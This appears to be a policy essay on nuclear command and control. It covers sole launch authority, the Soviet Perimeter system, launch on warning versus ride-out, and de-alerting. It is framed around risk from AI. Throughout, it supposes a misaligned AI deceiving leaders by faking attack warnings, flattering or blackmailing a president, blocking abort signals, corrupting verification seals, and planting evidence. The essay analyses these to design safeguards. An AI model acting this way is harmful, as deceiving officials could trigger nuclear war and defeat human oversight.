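Goldstein and Salib call the American president's sole launch authority a single point of potential failure, because an assassination could delay retaliation until officials established who was in command. Sole authority also makes deception easier, since a deceiver has to convince only one person.

Requiring a second official to agree would help a great deal if the two judged independently. A false report with a 20% chance of convincing each official would then have only a 4% chance of convincing both. But they would probably read the same briefing. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the briefing is good enough to fool everyone who reads it, and that otherwise each official independently has about a 6% chance of believing it. Any one official would still be fooled about 20% of the time, but both would be fooled about 15% of the time. Adding a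 third or fourth official would make almost no difference.

A second person would help most against an AI that targeted the president personally, through a private call, blackmail or months of flattering advice. They would be little help against corrupted warning data that every official sees, unless they had their own source of information, such as a direct line to the radar crews.

In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that an order to strike first was genuine and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Neither official would have to confirm that the intelligence behind the order was true. The proposal would protect better against an impulsive president than against a deceived one, though the delay might give someone time to find the deception. Dumbacher's suggestion to give intelligence professionals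 time to validate the evidence before a first strike deals with deception more directly.

Requiring more signatures also raises the chance that a valid order is blocked. If two officials each have an independent 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing during an attack, there is a 19% chance that at least one stops the response. This matters much more when missiles may land within minutes than for a first strike, which leaders can usually discuss for hours. Reformers therefore tend to exempt retaliation from the extra signatures. That leaves a serious gap, because a president who believed a false warning would think the strike was retaliation and use the exemption.

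Russia may already have a form of shared control. Its defence minister and chief of the general staff have their own nuclear briefcases, but outsiders disagree about whether the president needs their consent to launch.

### Why governments might hand over the decision anyway

Governments may instead let more people, or even machines, order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might spread launch authority more widely if it feared that drones run by advanced AI could kill the president. Others could then order a launch if the president were killed, but deception would become much easier because an AI could try to fool each commander in turn. If ten commanders could each order a launch alone, and each had an independent 2% chance of believing a false report, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one believed it (1 − 0.98^10).

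The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar reason. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official who operated it. David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* adds that leaders had to activate the system first, that the officers on duty sat in a deep bunker, and that special rockets would have broadcast their order to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without people.

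Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it did not have to fire before they were certain of an attack. But it also shows how little a human-only launch rule can guarantee. A system like this could comply with the Biden-Xi statement, because a person made the final decision. But the officer in the bunker would have known little beyond what the system detected and that nobody in Moscow was answering. An AI that could fake the signs of an explosion and cut the lines to Moscow would have given that officer a strong reason to launch.

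Schwartz and Horowitz cite the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own modern dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to consider such systems if they fear that a rival's AI could disarm them. A weaker state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous and do not recommend them.

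One of their examples, a system that launches unless it regularly receives a signal to abort, would be risky even if nothing tried to deceive it. If it needed a signal every hour, and each signal had a 1 in a million chance of failing, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 0.9% a year. An AI that wanted to cause a launch would only have to block the signal, without forging an order or convincing anyone.

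Governments might also automate a launch to make their threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring retaliation, but a machine would carry it out regardless. To test whether automation makes such a threat more effective, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 serving British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that an automated system would launch if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while the rest read that people controlled the launch in the normal way.

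Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the automated threat. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when they faced the automated threat, even though on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their own estimates, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer.

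The result for the public is probably real. With two groups of about 500, the margin of error for a simple comparison is at most about six points. With two groups of about 50, it can be as high as 20 points, so the politicians' nine-point difference could easily be chance unless the full analysis was more precise. Respondents also learned from the scenario that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to persuade its enemies of this, and they would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear use.

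They think the temptation would be strongest for a government that was losing a conventional war or feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. If such a government gave in, a misaligned AI could do great harm. In the Estonian scenario, false data showing NATO forces on the move would be enough to start a nuclear attack, and no officer would have the chance to question the data. A human-only launch rule would prevent this, but governments in the worst crises would have the most reason to break it.

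Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to threaten sanctions against any country that builds an automated launch system. They also recommend stronger second-strike forces, because a government confident it could retaliate has less need for a machine to do it. Stronger forces would not remove the temptation to build such a system for a government that wanted to use automated threats to win territory.

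## Nuclear postures that tolerate false warning

A government that keeps machines out of the launch decision can also give the people making it more than the few minutes that launch on warning allows. If they can wait for better evidence, they could believe a false warning for an hour without starting a war.

A government could demand stronger confirmation before it launches, adopt a ride-out posture, or give up the missiles that an attack would destroy in their silos. It could also practise de-alerting, which means making physical or procedural changes so that weapons take longer to launch. These options are in rough order of how much they reduce a country's dependence on warning.

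### One false alarm under two postures

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), American satellites would detect a launch within three minutes. Officers would have another three or four minutes to judge the warning, and commanders would brief the president for no more than a minute. The president would then have at most 12 minutes to decide, and American missiles could leave their silos a couple of minutes after the order.

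Suppose that an AI makes the warning system show a Russian attack, that the president believes it, and that engineers need an hour to find the error.

| Minutes after the apparent launch | Launch on warning | Ride-out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Satellites seem to show an attack | Satellites seem to show an attack |
| 8 | The president hears the options | The president hears that the decision can wait |
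| 20 | The president orders a launch | Leaders move to safety |
| 22 | American missiles leave their silos | No missile leaves |
| 30 | No Russian warhead lands, but nobody can recall the American missiles | No Russian warhead lands, so the alarm is probably false |
| 37 | Russia fires back | Officers keep checking |
| 52 | American warheads land in Russia | Officers keep checking |
| 60 | Engineers find the error | Engineers find the error |
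| 67 | Russian warheads land in the United States | No war has started |

The Russian response time comes from *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), which reports that Russian procedures allowed less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send out the order. Russian officers would be looking at real missiles, so careful checking would only confirm the attack. The American engineers would find their error seven minutes before the first Russian warheads landed, too late to stop them.

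Under ride-out, the president would not have to wait for the engineers, because by minute 30 the absence of explosions would be good evidence that the alarm was false. An AI could respond by faking a second wave of missiles or reports of explosions. But reports of explosions are much easier to check than a radar track, since someone can telephone the city reported destroyed.

A deceiver would need to keep a false alarm going for only about 20 minutes, but most accidental alarms have ended sooner. In 1995, Russian officers took about eight minutes to establish that the Norwegian rocket was heading out to sea, a few minutes before their deadline. Staff at American warning centres took eight minutes to sort out confusing data in two false alarms, and the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that they lost their posts for being too slow.

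### A stricter standard of confirmation

The smallest change is to keep launch on warning but require more evidence before launching. The US government says it already does this with its "launch under attack" option, under which it would confirm a warning with several independent sensors and consider what the attacker seemed to intend. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that nobody can be sure of a nuclear attack until they detect nuclear explosions.

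A government could require a detonation before launching, the middle course that Hays describes. In the example above, this would move the president's deadline from minute 20 to about minute 30. The delay would expose the false alarm, but in a real attack the country would lose whatever the first warheads hit.

Better sensors could supply stronger evidence without this drawback. Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, summarises a 2003 RAND study, *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow*, which compared ten ways to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised launch. One was to put sensors outside American and Russian silos to detect the heat, smoke or shaking of a launch and report it to the other country. If satellites showed 200 missiles rising from silos whose sensors had detected no launch, officers would have good reason to doubt the satellites. The sensors would not cover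 submarines or missiles on trucks, and an AI that corrupted their signals could make a false attack more convincing.

RAND also suggested moving American missile submarines away from Russia, because missiles launched from nearby could arrive in about ten minutes. Moving them would give Russian leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, which would protect Americans too. Russia would find it very hard to check that the submarines had moved, since they are designed to stay hidden.

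Outsiders cannot verify the standard for confirming a warning of attack, because it exists only in secret procedures. A stricter standard is worth having anyway, but the president would still have to decide by a deadline, and an AI that could corrupt several sensors might make a false warning meet the standard in time.

### Riding out an attack

Planning to ride out an attack gives the president hours or days more to decide. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposed removing launch on warning from the president's options. The peace group Science for Peace argues that this change needs no verification. A country that adopts it can no longer start a war by launching on its own false alarm, even if its rival doesn't believe it has made the change.

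American governments have come close to this position without adopting it. In 1998, Defense Secretary William Cohen said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning, but that an enemy could never be sure it would wait. Barack Obama promised as a candidate to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert", then kept the rapid-launch options in his 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy. The Trump administration kept them in 2018. The Biden administration said in its 2022 review that American forces could withstand a first attack, but it also kept the ability to launch during one.

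Keeping the option to launch on warning has a drawback even if no president intends to use it, because officers have to practise for it. General Lee Butler, who commanded American nuclear forces in the early 1990s, said that planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived.

Ride-out works only if leaders, communications and enough weapons survive the attack. *Reykjavik Revisited* presents this requirement as an advantage because it would make governments pay more attention to protecting their command systems. But it also gives an intruder more to gain from disrupting communications, which could revive the "use it or lose it" fear.

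This condition was much harder for Russia to meet in 1997. Blair and colleagues reported that Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and kept most of its truck-mounted missiles in garages. Its General Staff apparently feared that it could retaliate with only tens of missiles after an American first strike. A government in that position cannot make it safe to ride out an attack just by announcing that it will do so.

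### Retiring or dispersing silo missiles

Silos create much of the pressure to launch quickly because an enemy knows exactly where they are. If a country retired its silo missiles and relied on submarines, it would lose far fewer weapons by waiting. This would remove one of the main reasons for having a deadline, though it wouldn't add a fixed number of minutes. Some pressure would remain, because an attack could still kill the president or destroy the command posts.

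In 2018, the disarmament group Global Zero proposed phasing out America's Minuteman III missiles over ten years and cancelling their replacement. The US government is going ahead with the replacement. Retiring the missiles would be fairly easy to verify, since demolished silos are visible in satellite images.

Defenders of silo missiles argue that the missiles act as a "warhead sponge", because an enemy planning a first strike would have to use hundreds of warheads on them. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the missiles would do this whether or not they were ready to fire. This is a good answer to people who oppose taking the missiles off alert, but it does not help the case for removing them entirely.

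Dispersal keeps land-based missiles but hides them, usually on trucks, as Russia and China both do. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the idea was politically unacceptable in the United States because people would be frightened to see nuclear missiles on their roads. The trucks also have to leave their garages to be safe, and if they leave only in a crisis, the other side may think they are preparing to attack.

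### Making a quick launch physically impossible

A president who has promised to ride out an attack can break that promise if the warning looks convincing enough. Physical de-alerting gives much stronger protection because even a completely deceived president has to wait while crews prepare the weapons. In the worked example, a 24-hour delay would leave 23 hours to spare after the engineers found the error.

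The main estimates of how long each step would take to reverse come from Blair and colleagues, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas 2001), a study for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

| Step | Time to reverse | How a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a safety switch in each silo | About half a day to two days for the American force | Inspections inside the silos | Quick and easy to reverse in secret |
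| Remove a guidance or power part | Hours to days | Inspections and sensors on silo doors | The missile may have a hidden backup |
| Block the silo doors | At least hours per silo | Inspections, partly by satellite | Every repair requires unblocking the door |
| Remove warheads | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for many | Satellites and inspections | Stored warheads may be easier to attack or steal |
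| Reduce readiness of submarines at sea | 18 to 72 hours, depending on the plan | Very difficult | The rival has to trust the promise |

Every Minuteman silo already has the safety switch, which protects maintenance workers. It breaks the circuit that would ignite the missile's first stage, but the launch crew can still monitor the missile from their underground control centre. An intruder who forged a launch command could not fire the missile until someone entered the silo and reset the switch by hand.

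If silo missiles were taken off alert, a deceived president could still order submarines to fire, and they can do so within 15 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts this risk because submarines are likely to survive an attack, so the president has no need to rush. Removing the time pressure makes a mistaken launch much less likely, but a quick one would remain possible unless submarine launches were delayed too.

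Blair and colleagues proposed that the United States start by disabling all its Minuteman III missiles and putting submarines at sea on at least 24 hours' notice, in the hope that Russia would follow. Up to 576 American warheads would remain at sea where an enemy could not find them. RAND's plan was more gradual. The United States would start by taking the 150 missiles in about a third of its silos off alert, and Russia would later do the same with an equal number. Sensors would monitor both sides.

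A commission led by retired General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, proposed the most ambitious timetable. The United States and Russia would take 20% of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year and all of them within ten years, and other nuclear powers would later join a wider agreement (Global Zero, 2015). Many non-nuclear states also want lower alert levels. Chile, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria and Switzerland introduced a resolution on the subject in 2007, and the General Assembly has adopted several since, according to a United Nations paper.

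By 2006, governments had carried out none of the main proposals. *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, published that year, mentions complaints that verified measures were cumbersome or unnecessary. Verification has since become harder. Blair and colleagues planned to use inspections under START I, which expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, expired in February 2026.

Karas judged possible steps by whether each side could verify them, afford them, keep its weapons safe from attack and restore them to alert about as fast as the other. He found none that convincingly met all his criteria. But he explained that how strict the test is depends on how many weapons someone thinks deterrence requires. If a few hundred warheads at sea are enough, a rival that secretly restores some of its missiles to alert gains little. The disagreement is therefore more about how much destruction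 a country must be able to threaten than about the mechanics of taking missiles off alert.

### What happened when countries lowered their alert

President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. For decades, some of them had stood ready to take off within minutes. Crews moved the bombers' nuclear weapons into storage, so returning to alert would take up to 24 hours. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and maintenance crews set the missiles' safety switches within two days.

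Mikhail Gorbachev responded a week later by ordering more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines to be deactivated. Neither leader waited for a treaty. This is good evidence that governments can lower alert levels quickly when they want to, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Relations were improving, the Minuteman IIs were already due for elimination, and both countries still had thousands of other warheads ready to fire.

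A 1994 agreement between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries achieved much less, because crews could restore the targets within seconds. Blair and colleagues add that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its wartime target.

China is the most important example of a nuclear power that did not keep its weapons on high alert. In 2016 it still stored its warheads separately from its missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, so a false warning could not have led to an immediate launch. But some Chinese officers were already arguing that China should build an early-warning system and put missiles on alert. They feared that accurate American weapons could destroy much of China's arsenal, and that missile defences could then stop the rest.

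China has since moved in that direction with its "early warning counterstrike" posture, a form of launch on warning that Richter and Tom examine. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new. China may therefore be giving up its ability to wait when its operators have the least experience recognising errors.

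The group hoped that China might stay off alert if the United States took its own missiles off alert. That was more plausible in 2016 than it is now, because China has since built the silos and would have to reverse an existing policy.

### Races to restore alert and the loss of silo missiles

The Obama administration rejected lower alert rates for missiles in 2010 because it feared a race to raise them again in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* quotes the administration's argument that de-alerting could give an enemy "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". If one country could rearm in half a day and its rival needed three weeks, the faster one would have more weapons ready for almost all of those three weeks.

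The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that if governments removed launch on warning from their war plans, they would have no reason to race to put the missiles back on alert, because submarines could retaliate without them. Valery Yarynich, a retired Russian colonel who had worked for the General Staff, and his co-authors also concluded that both countries could greatly lower alert levels without making a crisis less stable.

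The group goes too far in claiming that such a race "could not occur", because leaders might restore their missiles to alert out of fear even if their submarines were safe. But the race would take days, which makes it less dangerous than having to decide within minutes whether to launch. Karas compares de-alerted powers to two gunfighters who have left their guns with the barman and can still collect them, but have time to reconsider the fight first.

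A misaligned AI could try to start such a race with a false report that a rival was putting its warheads back. The systems that verify de-alerting would be obvious targets. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that would report by satellite if someone replaced a missing part. An AI that corrupted those reports could make a country appear to be cheating when it wasn't. The accused country could invite inspectors to look at the missile, whereas a 30-minute warning would leave no time for an inspection.

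One objection to waiting is that a real attack may destroy nearly all of a country's silo missiles. For the United States in 2016, that meant about 450 missiles with one warhead each. The US submarines within range of their targets carried about as many warheads, and other US submarines were also at sea. A 2012 Pentagon study, cited by the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage from a first strike, mainly because of these submarines. An attacker would also probably need about two warheads to destroy each silo.

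For the United States, then, losing the silo missiles would be serious but tolerable if it meant avoiding a mistaken launch. This might not be true for a country that has few submarines or whose submarines an enemy could find.

### AI that finds submarines and mobile missiles

Ride-out depends on hiding weapons, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make hiding them much harder. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment to about a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford surveillance systems that are too expensive today.

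He describes radar satellites that would look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites had found. The same radar satellites could track missiles on trucks. Thousands of interceptors in orbit might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

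Winter-Levy is much more doubtful that a search for submarines would succeed. Seawater blocks most radar, drones have limited endurance, and a defender can broadcast recordings of a submarine to create a false target. In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani made a similar point about missiles on trucks, which countries can hide under netting or surround with decoys. Winter-Levy also cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

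An attacker has to destroy all of the submarines at nearly the same time. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of eight submarines, there would still be about a 34% chance that at least one escaped (1 − 0.95^8), possibly with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. This calculation assumes that the chances of destroying each submarine are independent. But a new detection method that worked against one would probably work against the others, so a breakthrough in detection would be more dangerous than the 34% figure suggests.

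Geist and Lohn warned that governments may react even without such a breakthrough. Pimpale fears they would shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. This reaction may be the most immediate danger, because a country cannot easily prove that a rival has not found its submarines.

A misaligned AI could also prepare for a later deception by weakening a government's confidence in its ride-out posture. A slanted intelligence tool could convince the government that its submarines were exposed, and the government might return to launch on warning. A false alarm could then cause a launch that the ride-out posture would have prevented.

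But launch on warning would be a poor remedy even if the submarines were exposed. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, half the time before the president's deadline in the worked example. He also thinks AI-assisted hacking could confuse or delay a warning system. More submarines, better decoys and quieter engines would protect a deterrent without making false warnings more dangerous, though Pimpale doubts that a country far behind in AI could afford to keep up.

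### What a slower posture leaves untouched

These postures mainly reduce the danger from false warnings. They would not stop an AI from provoking a conventional war or from deepening leaders' fear of a rival through months of slanted advice. A ride-out posture concerns retaliation, so a president who keeps the option of striking first could still order a strike based on forged evidence. De-alerting would slow that strike only if it covered the weapons the president wanted to use. The proposals here mostly concern long-range missiles, so they might not delay the use of a shorter-range nuclear weapon on a battlefield.

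Riding out an attack before retaliating gives little protection against a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two states into fighting, because an explosion does not reveal who caused it. Investigators might need weeks to trace a nuclear weapon that exploded in a port. An AI that had planted false evidence, or that helped to analyse the real evidence, could mislead them throughout that time.
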